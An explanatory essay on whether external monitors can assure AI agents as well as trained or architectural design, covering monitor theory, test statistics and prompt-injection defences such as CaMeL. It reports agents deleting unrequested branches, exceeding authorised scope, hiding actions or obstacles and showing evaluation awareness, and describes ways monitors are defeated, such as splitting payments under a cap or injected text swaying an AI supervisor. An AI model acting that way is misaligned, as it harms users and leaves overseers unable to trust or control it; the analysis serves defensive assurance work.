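# Can external supervision assure AI agents as well as their own design can?

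## What is being compared, and what does it mean to assure an agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task with little human direction between steps. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages, so its errors can take effect before anyone has read them, whereas a chatbot returns text to a person who decides what to do with it. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of agents in software development, healthcare and financial services.

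Companies increasingly run agents under a supervisory layer, a system outside the agent that observes its actions or reasoning and can report, block or change them. (The advisory firm Gartner calls products that supervise other AI agents "guardian agents".) The other way to prevent harm is through design properties, which are features the agent gets from its training or architecture that make a harm unlikely or impossible. A company can add supervision to an agent it did not build, but usually only the model's developer can change how the underlying model behaves. How far supervision can substitute for design therefore matters to buyers and their regulators.

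### One deletion and three ways to prevent it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, describes a case adapted from that log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control program Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Developers keep branches on their own machines and on a shared server, and deleting a local branch leaves the server's copy in place until the user deletes it separately (Loeliger 2009, *Version Control with Git*). The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. No attacker was involved. Anthropic attributes incidents like this one to overeagerness, meaning that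 the agent was trying to help and went further than the user would have approved.

The agent could have asked which branches the user meant, or kept to the local ones. This kind of caution is a design property that the model acquires in training. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, includes 55 tasks that measure it directly. In these tasks, the request is harmless but vague, urgent or liable to have irreversible effects, and the agent should stop, narrow the scope, ask for clarification or refuse the unsafe default. Models differ in how cautious they are. Anthropic reports a substantial reduction in reckless and destructive actions from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, though this is a developer's assessment of its own product.

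Permissions could have stopped the command. GitHub, a widely used host for shared code, documents a "Restrict deletions" rule in *Available rules for rulesets*. Once an administrator selects it, only users with bypass permissions can delete branches whose names match a chosen pattern. The server would have refused the agent's request, whatever the reasons for it. Such a rule is an environmental limit, a fixed bound on what an agent can reach that involves no judgement of its actions. A sandbox, which closes off part of a computer or network from the agent, is another. These limits depend on correct set-up. An agent often works with its user's credentials, and if that user holds bypass permissions, the deletion goes through.

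A supervisory layer could also have caught the command. This layer is a second system that compares the proposed command with the user's request before anything runs. It would have blocked the deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible, the same reasons Anthropic gives for blocking this command in its own product.

Controls on AI are commonly called "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on the subject, asks whether that concept is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Controls can first be divided into intrinsic ones, which belong to the AI system itself, and extrinsic ones, which act from outside it. In the branch case, the agent's trained caution is intrinsic, while GitHub's rule and the supervisor that reviews commands are extrinsic. Comparing design with supervision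 therefore also requires separating fixed limits, such as GitHub's rule, from systems that assess what an agent is doing, such as the supervisor.

Some supervisors can block an agent's actions, while others can only report them afterward. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists, among the controls on highly autonomous AI, a classifier that can block individual actions and an offline monitor, which is an AI model that reviews records of past actions. In the branch case, an offline monitor would find the deletion only after the branches were gone. Its report might prompt someone to restore them from a colleague's copy and tighten the permissions. Preventing irreversible harm, such as the publication of confidential data, requires a supervisor that acts before the command runs.

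Supervisors also reach their verdicts in different ways. One might apply a fixed rule, such as blocking the deletion of any branch that the user's message doesn't name. A person can read and check such a rule, but it covers only what its author foresaw. An AI model can interpret requests the author didn't foresee, but it can also misinterpret requests. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual for the controls on its coding agent Claude Code, describes a supervising model that treats a user's instruction not to send changes to the shared server as a reason to block the agent from doing so. But the model rereads the conversation at every check, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. The manual tells users who need "a hard guarantee" to write a deny rule instead. A deny rule is an environmental limit because it blocks a listed command regardless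 of what the user has said or the agent has done. A rule that takes the request or the agent's earlier actions into account is a form of supervision.

### Why environmental limits form a separate class

Advocates of good design and advocates of supervision both count sandboxes and permissions as part of their own approach. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) attributes reliability to an agent's architecture, in which it includes both least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and the monitors that watch the agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the term "safety-by-design" for a scheme that includes access controls, independent verification and monitoring. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (2024) uses much the same phrase for guardrails that check an agent while it runs. *Reliability Engineering for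 AI Systems* (2026), by contrast, lists isolated sandboxes and default-deny network access as external controls and contrasts them with alignment training. Qi and colleagues group permission gates, sandboxes and runtime shields together as safeguards, but they also include human oversight and security policies in their definition of agentic AI.

Whether a safeguard is classified as design or supervision can decide the result of the comparison. Suppose a company protects its GitHub branches against deletion and finds after a year that no agent has deleted one. Whichever category the protection is put in gets credit for a perfect record. But the year without deletions is no evidence of the agents' caution or the supervisor's accuracy, because any attempt would have failed.

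A fair comparison keeps the limits the same and changes only one other thing. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends testing any control this way, by running identical tests with the control on and off and comparing the probability that a failure leads to harm. It divides the upper bound on that probability with the control on by the lower bound with it off, so that a small sample does not exaggerate the control's benefit. If tests put the probability between 1% and 3% with a supervisor and between 10% and 20% without one, the cautious ratio is 3 to 10, and the supervisor is credited with removing 70% of the harm.

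If restricting an agent's permissions can easily prevent a harm, there may be little need for design or supervision to prevent it. But an agent needs some access to be useful. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation. A developer who wants old branches removed from the server needs an agent that can remove them. The comparison between design and supervision is therefore about the actions that an agent's permissions still allow.

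### The parts of an assurance claim

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated property holds in a stated setting. The property must be specific enough to test, such as "the agent deletes no remote branch that the user did not ask it to delete", rather than something as vague as "the agent is safe".

The setting includes the version of the model, the tools and permissions it has, and the kinds of request it receives. Results from small test repositories with clear instructions may not carry over to a company's shared server and users in a hurry. A test is also a setting. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 mentions concerning hints of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poorer guide to its behaviour in use.

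The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* says that some evidence concerns the development process and some concerns the product. In the branch case, process evidence might show how the developer trained the model to handle ambiguous requests, while product evidence would include test results and records of use. Large systems need a logical structure to organize this evidence, usually an assurance case or safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

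The remaining part is the degree of confidence. A manager can weigh "fewer than one unwanted deletion in 1,000 clean-up tasks, with 95% confidence" against the harm of losing a branch, but can't do the same with "extensively tested".

Supervision could assure an agent "as well as" design does in three senses. The phrase could mean that both lead to the same rate of harm, so that over 10,000 clean-up requests, a cautious agent working alone loses as many branches as a less cautious agent under supervision. It could mean that both assure the same range of properties. A supervisor that blocks the deletion prevents a loss, but whether the user then gets a sensible question, a tidy set of local branches or an abandoned task depends largely on the agent. Or it could mean that the evidence for both is equally strong. Two arrangements can have the same true rate of harm, but if one has been tested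 100 times and the other 10,000 times, the longer record justifies more confidence.

Supervision could succeed on one of these and fail on another. A simple blocking rule may protect against only a few harms, yet offer better evidence that it works than any amount of training, because an engineer can check the whole rule. An AI supervisor may cover far more kinds of harm but have an error rate that nobody has measured in the setting where a company wants to use it.

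### Error rates and base rates

Two rates describe how accurate a blocking supervisor is. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The two usually trade off, since a supervisor that blocks more readily catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more legitimate work.

Neither number measures how many harms will occur, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. If an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a supervisor that misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones will catch about 8 of the harmful actions and miss about 2. It will also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so about five in six of its blocks will stop something harmless, despite the low false-positive rate. Anthropic published these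 two error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, but they come from separate sets of actions, so the example is an illustration and not a forecast.

The balance shifts when the same supervisor watches a more careful or a more reckless agent:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that stop a harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
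| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The number of missed harms depends on the agent's own behaviour, so a supervisor's error rates alone cannot assure a rate of harm. The table also holds constant the share of harmful actions that the supervisor misses. That share might rise as the agent improves, because better training could remove the crude mistakes and leave the ones that are hard to recognise.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the agent tries another approach, it loses a little time. If a person has to examine 48 blocked actions to find the 8 that matter, their attention may lapse, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

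### What a record without failures can show

Developers often report that an agent or a supervisor had no failures in a test, but this does not mean that its failure rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) traces this warning in the statistical literature to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. By their rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

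If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *R-BED* gives test sizes of 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1% and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%.

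Many AI tests are too small to support strong claims about how rarely a model causes harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 would get through a 313-prompt test with no harmful responses 73% of the time. A perfect score on the largest test suite it reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, would put an upper bound of 0.14% on the harm rate. A perfect score on *AgentCanary*'s 55 tasks with vague or risky requests would lower the bound only to about 5%.

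For a supervisor's false-negative rate, n includes only harmful actions. If the supervisor in the example above had caught all 10 harmful actions among the 10,000, the upper bound on its false-negative rate would still be about 26%, and the 9,990 harmless actions would not lower it. A long period of use without incident can therefore provide very little evidence of how well a supervisor catches harm, particularly when the agent it watches rarely attempts any.

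The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models under supervision. If the attempts were all independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario may well end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The correct bound for attacks like these probably lies between the two, and the test gives no bound for other kinds of attack.

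## Which properties can a monitor enforce?

Testing can show how often a supervisor makes mistakes, but even a perfectly accurate monitor cannot enforce some requirements. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies the simplest kind of monitor can enforce. This kind of monitor watches the steps of a single run of a program and halts the program if its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Tools that analyse a program's code before it runs fall outside Schneider's class, because their analysis can cover every possible run.

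### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself. There is some test p that applies to single runs, and a program satisfies the policy if p holds for every run the program can produce.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If p fails for the opening part of a run, it fails for every run that begins that way. Without this condition, the monitor might let a violation pass in the hope of a repair, and the program might stop before the repair came.
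- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If p fails for a run, it already fails for some finite opening part of that run.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property, meaning only that some identifiable bad event never happens. An example is "The agent never deletes a branch that the user did not name." "The agent finishes the clean-up" is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. It is not a safety property because the agent might still finish at the next step, however long it has taken.

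Schneider illustrates the difference with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller can stop working. Similarly, a monitor can block every deletion the user did not request, but it can't make the agent ask which branches the user meant.

A few safety properties are also unenforceable. "No user waits more than 60 seconds for a reply" has an identifiable bad event, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the limit were 60 steps by the agent, a monitor could enforce it by halting the agent before it exceeded the limit, though the user would still have no reply.

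Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more of them starting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observed action. If the rule gives no next state, the monitor halts the program. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, and needs only two states:

| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
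|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Allow, and move to "File read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt | Allow |

The automaton can allow sending until a read occurs and forbid it afterwards, because its state records whether a read has occurred. A permission has no such record, so it must either allow sending or forbid it altogether. Basin et al. (2012) place history-based access control, in which access depends on past events, among the policies that monitors can enforce.

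Monitors of this kind are also easy to combine. Several running at once enforce all of their policies, because any one of them can halt the agent. But halting too often never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that halted an agent before its first action would enforce all of these policies while preventing all useful work. A guarantee that nothing bad happens therefore has little value without a measure of how much the agent can still do.

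### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Theorists later studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They modelled these monitors as "edit automata" and proved that such monitors can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

Suppose a company requires an entry in its accounts for every payment, and its agent pays first and writes the entry afterward. Between the two steps, the run violates the requirement. A monitor that can only halt the run must either block the payment or let it through, in which case the entry may never be written. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself.

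This works for actions that can wait and for missing steps that someone could specify in advance. A monitor would have more trouble inserting a sensible question about which branches to delete, because writing one requires understanding the request. An AI supervisor might be able to write one, but it would then be doing part of the agent's job.

A supervisor that refuses one command and lets the agent try another gains less enforcement power. Schneider found that monitors that can either notify a program of a violation or halt it enforce exactly the same policies as monitors that can only halt it.

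### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

Limits on the flow of information fail Schneider's first condition, that the policy judge each run by itself. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and then emails a contractor that the budget meeting is on Tuesday. If the agent would have written "Tuesday" whatever the file contained, the email reveals nothing about salaries. But if it chooses Tuesday when salaries are over budget and Thursday when they are not, a contractor who has noticed the pattern learns that salaries are over budget. The agent's actions are identical in both cases, so a monitor can't tell them apart without comparing runs in which the file had different contents, and it has only one run. Security researchers use the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on sets of runs.

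Monitors that claim to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading. The ban makes this kind of leak impossible, but it also blocks harmless emails. For example, an agent preparing a quarterly report may have to read a customer database and email the result, which the ban would prevent.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a graded rule. The monitor records the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed. When the agent tries to send data outside the company, the monitor divides that level by the maximum on the scale to get a score. If the highest level so far is 3 out of 5, every outgoing message scores 0.6, and the company decides which scores lead to a block or a request for approval. The score doesn't depend on what the message contains, so an email about Tuesday's meeting scores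 the same as one with the salary file attached. Kaptein and colleagues treat the score as the probability of a violation, although a ratio of sensitivity labels is not an estimate from data. They list calibration among the open problems.

### The same limit in safety engineering

Secure systems often rely on a security kernel, a small and simple component that guarantees the security of the whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked, from the perspective of safety engineering, whether a kernel could guarantee other properties too. He concluded that it could rigorously rule out certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not. Schneider notes that Rushby made the same distinction between safety and liveness, though with less formal arguments.

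*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) requires that a safety kernel control everything its safety rule refers to, and that no sequence of operations, inside or outside the kernel, can break the rule. Ammann's kernel ensures that whenever two directions of traffic conflict, at least one has a red light. Lights that stayed red in every direction would satisfy this rule, so the kernel doesn't guarantee that traffic ever moves.

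*Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, a dissertation whose case studies include a university's nuclear reactor, reports that safety kernels can feasibly enforce policies "directly related to device operation". Operating a device often depends on a few signals that a kernel can control, but whether an AI agent causes harm may depend on things outside a kernel's control, such as what an email implies or what a user wanted.

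### A $5,000 payment in five parts

An agent can follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, suggests five tests of a company's controls. One concerns a policy that caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, and a monitor that checks single actions allows them all because each is within the cap.

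A better monitor would cap the total paid against each invoice, which is also a safety property. The bad event is the transfer that takes the total over the limit, and to detect it the monitor must store how much the agent has already paid against each invoice. The first transfer brings the total to $1,000 and passes. The second would bring it to $2,000, so the monitor blocks it. Forrester describes a similar method used by vendors of process software. The software ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice, so it doesn't need to interpret the agent's plan.

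Both methods still let the first $1,000 through. To block that too, the monitor would need to get the invoice amount before the agent paid anything. Both methods would also block instalments the company had agreed with its supplier.

Kaptein and colleagues give a general way to describe what information a monitor needs. They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) that estimates the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has taken, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared across all the company's agents. A simple permission uses only A and the type of action in s*. A cap on single transfers also uses the amount in s*. A cap on the total transferred needs P as well, or Σ if several agents can pay the same invoice.

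Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the monitor store a few values, such as the number of steps so far and whether a person has given approval, and update them after each action. It then doesn't have to reread the whole history at each step. For the payment, it would also store the total paid against the invoice.

Some definitions of compliance leave out this memory. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines a run as compliant if every step is within the agent's permissions and satisfies the rules that apply to it. By this definition, all five transfers comply unless each step's record includes the running total.

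Deciding which total to store requires knowing why the company set the cap, and the policy gives only a number. At least three purposes are plausible:

| Purpose of the cap | What the monitor must store | Do the five transfers violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager should approve large purchases | The total for each purchase | Yes, unless a manager approved the $5,000 |
| Misuse of the account should cause only limited losses | The total for each day, across all agents | It depends on a daily limit that nobody has set |
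| The bank accepts transfers of up to $1,000 | Nothing | No |

A supervisor cannot determine which purpose is right from any record of the agent's actions, because the same five transfers violate the policy under one purpose and are routine under another. An AI supervisor could guess, perhaps often correctly, but it would be enforcing its own interpretation of the policy rather than a decision the company had made. A well-designed agent would have the same problem, though it could ask about the cap before paying anything.

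Approval rules can leave the same kind of gap. One example policy from Kaptein and colleagues blocks a high-risk agent from taking an external action unless a human approval appears somewhere in its history. The rule as written would let a manager's approval of one email also count for a later, unrelated email. The company has to specify what each approval covers.

### Three conditions for a reference monitor

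A monitor can't enforce even the right rule on actions it never checks. A 1972 study that James Anderson led for the US Air Force set three conditions for a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to access a computer's data. The system must always invoke the monitor, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Whether a company's systems always invoke an AI supervisor depends mainly on where the company places it. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way a program can send one. Such a definition is hard to write when an agent can write and run its own code. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, but have not proved, that the architecture intercepts all of such an agent's actions. Limiting the agent's environment can support this assumption.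 If the agent's sandbox has only one connection to the outside, a supervisor placed there can check everything that leaves.

Checking every step with a large model would be slow and expensive, so a company may want to leave some steps unchecked. Schneider notes that a monitor can safely skip steps that would not change its state, but the component that decides what to skip then needs the same protection as the monitor.

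Denying the agent write access to a fixed rule and to the monitor's stored values is usually enough to protect the rule from tampering. A company can isolate an AI supervisor's software in the same way. But the supervisor bases its verdicts on text, some of which comes from the agent or from files and web pages the agent has opened, so prompt injection could influence a verdict without changing the supervisor's code. The supervisor may also lose track of a user's instruction, as Claude Code's supervisor can in a long conversation.

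An AI supervisor built on a large language model fails the size condition. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* presents it as a benefit that only a small kernel needs to be verified, instead of a large body of application software. Ammann adds that a kernel as complex as the software around it has little practical advantage. Nobody can analyse every case that a large language model might meet, so the evidence for an AI supervisor must come largely from tests of its error rates.

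Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. The decisions can still be wrong, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time. The paper treats a call to an AI judge as another step in the agent's history, so a company can combine the judge with a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any outgoing email the judge has not approved. Engineers could then verify that no email leaves without approval, but not that every email sent is harmless, because the judge might approve a harmful one by mistake.

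### Observing harm in time

A monitor also needs some sign of harm while there is still time to prevent it. The University of York's work on guardrails gives the example of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where a patient may be harmed before any outside measurement shows it. Suppose an AI system chooses drug doses and a monitor watches the patient's blood pressure. By the time the blood pressure reveals a mistake, the drug is already in the patient's body, and halting the system can prevent only the next dose.

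The monitor could instead compare each proposed dose with a fixed maximum. This would catch extreme errors, but a dose below the maximum might still be wrong for a particular patient. Recognising such an error would take much of the medical judgement needed to choose the dose.

Software agents can also cause delayed harm. An agent might make an ordinary-looking edit that puts a slightly wrong formula into a company's accounts, and the loss might appear months later. Tuan and Sanyal object that monitoring after deployment allows intervention only once harm has occurred. This is true of offline monitors, and some companies can use no other kind because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, some outside providers of agents supply logs but no way to intercept the agent's actions.

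Recognising harm in advance may be too hard for a simpler system. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.

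Ball and colleagues prove that models which external filters cannot make safe can exist. They don't show that any model in use is one of them, so their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe goes further than the theorem. They acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in contrived ways, and they note that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A payment that exceeds the limit for an invoice is easy to recognise, so the theorem is no obstacle to a monitor that enforces the limit. The theorem is a greater concern for supervisors that must judge whether a complicated request or plan is harmful.

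### Inside or outside the agent

Kaptein and colleagues argue that companies should enforce their policies outside the agent. They use the term "self-regulation" for guardrails that run inside the agent's own process. Such guardrails are part of the agent's code, and an agent that can write code could, in principle, bypass them. Even if it never does, the company cannot audit, update or enforce them independently. Kaptein and colleagues also argue that an agent may skip consulting an outside monitor if the consultation is voluntary. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

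Keeping the monitor separate from the agent also helps with assurance. If a developer replaces the model inside an agent, the evidence for an outside cap on payments still holds, provided that every payment still passes through it, but the new model's own caution would need new tests. The evidence for an AI supervisor only partly carries over, because its code stays the same but its error rate may change with the agent.

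*Think Before You Act* (2026) argues for putting governance inside the agent's reasoning. It criticizes one external system for intercepting actions only after the agent has finished reasoning. In the payment example, an agent that considered the spending policy while planning could request approval for the $5,000 before making any transfer. An outside monitor that tracked only the running total would block the second transfer and leave the invoice one-fifth paid.

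Traffic lights show how checks in different places can complement each other. Existing lights have a hardware device outside the controller that forces them into a safe state if it detects conflicting signals or changes that come too quickly. The device applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction. Ammann proposed adding a safety kernel to the controller's software, where it could check delays against each junction's settings. If an engineer had specified a total delay of 6 seconds, the hardware device would accept a delay of 5 seconds, but the kernel would detect the error. The hardware device would still be necessary, because a short circuit could turn on conflicting lights even when the controller had issued the right commands.

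Ammann's kernel shows the value of placing a check close to the information it needs. Because the kernel is a separate component that engineers can check, it isn't an argument for relying on the controller's own good behaviour. A company that buys an agent from an outside vendor may be unable to place a check this way. As Forrester observes, such an agent may expose neither its plans nor its individual actions, leaving the buyer to rely on limits on what the agent can reach and on the vendor's claims about its behaviour.

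## What can design properties guarantee, and how can they be checked?

The evidence that could support a vendor's claim about an agent's behaviour depends on the kind of property claimed. A developer can train a model to be cautious and then test how it behaves. An engineer can build an agent so that certain actions are impossible, and other engineers can check the construction. For some tasks, engineers may be able to prove that a plan is safe, given a mathematical description of everything the plan affects. A proof is stronger evidence than a test, but it usually covers a much narrower property.

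### Testing what a model tends to do

A trained model's caution comes from billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a deny rule. The evidence for that caution comes mostly from the model's behavior in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, whether it is honest with users about its coding work, and how it behaves in realistic work environments.

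OpenAI also simulates the model's everyday use. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the simulation covered more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags for misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of this size can support strong claims. By the rule of three, 54,000 independent tasks without a particular kind of failure would put the upper bound on its rate at about one in 18,000. But that bound would apply only to the kind of work OpenAI's staff do, and a hospital's requests might be quite different.

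A large sample is also less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its tests, which would normally put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. If it recognised 90% of them and behaved well because it did, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the bound rises to 1%. Nobody knows what percentage of tests a model recognises, because it can recognise one without saying so. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of evaluations, sometimes silently.

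### A model that failed its tests

Alignment tests can still stop a release. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. In September 2026, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

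Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up at the first refused command is safe but not very useful, and training it to persist may also teach it to persist where it should stop. OpenAI had not yet established whether this had happened with the model, and planned to investigate the cause.

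This is good evidence that the tests measured something, since a commercial product was held back because of them. It is also evidence that a model's good disposition can get worse from one version to the next even as the model becomes more capable. A buyer who had tested GPT-6 Astra thoroughly could not have assumed that GPT-6.1 would stay within scope just as well. Jain's public explanation, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", doesn't include a failure rate that a buyer could compare with its own needs.

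OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the previous update to establish stronger safeguards. The system card, which thezvi quotes, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. It also reports that GPT-6.2 is more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work and shows more signs of evaluation awareness. Thezvi thinks similar scores from a more test-aware model suggest that things are getting worse. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which the scores alone cannot show.

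A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If a model exceeds its authority even when it may suspect a test, there is little reason to expect more restraint in ordinary use. If it passes, doubts remain about sample size, whether it recognised the test, and how it would act in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour but doesn't rely on it alone. It also monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power.

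### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Prompt injection shows what architecture can add. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions hidden in emails and web pages, but the model still reads them and might obey. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that it sometimes will. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

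| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an injection might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misclassify that document |
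| Dual LLM | A planning model uses tools but never reads untrusted data, while a second model reads the data but has no tools | Corrupt the second model's answers |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

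All six work by preventing the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both agents and defences depend on current language models. They recommend asking which useful agents people can build securely today.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known system of the "code then execute" type. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user tells an agent to send the notes of a meeting to whoever chaired it, and the notes are in a shared file that outsiders can edit. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

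1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, finds the chair's address in them and emails the notes to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them under a variable name. The planning model never sees their contents.
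3. The program passes the notes to a second, "quarantined" model and asks for the chair's address. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can affect only the answer it returns.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source, and the label carries over to anything the program computes from it. Labels also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might allow the notes to go only to people who already have access to them.

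The first three steps protect the plan. If the planning model wrote branches for several cases, the notes may determine which one runs, but they can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, a term from computer security. It isn't enough by itself, because an attacker who edits the notes could still put in a false address, and the unaltered plan would send the notes there. Only the labels and the policy can prevent that.

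The labels also help with leaks such as the one from the salary file, which a monitor can't detect from the agent's actions alone. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program itself, so it can follow each value from its source. The label on the date of the budget meeting shows whether the program took it from a public calendar, in which case the email can go out, or computed it from the salary file.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that some programs could leak secrets past CaMeL's labels, and they note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof ruling out such leaks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically carry over when several CaMeL agents instruct one another, and they restored it by changing how the agents communicate.

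### What the protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, with attacks planted in the data. In the revised version of their paper, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

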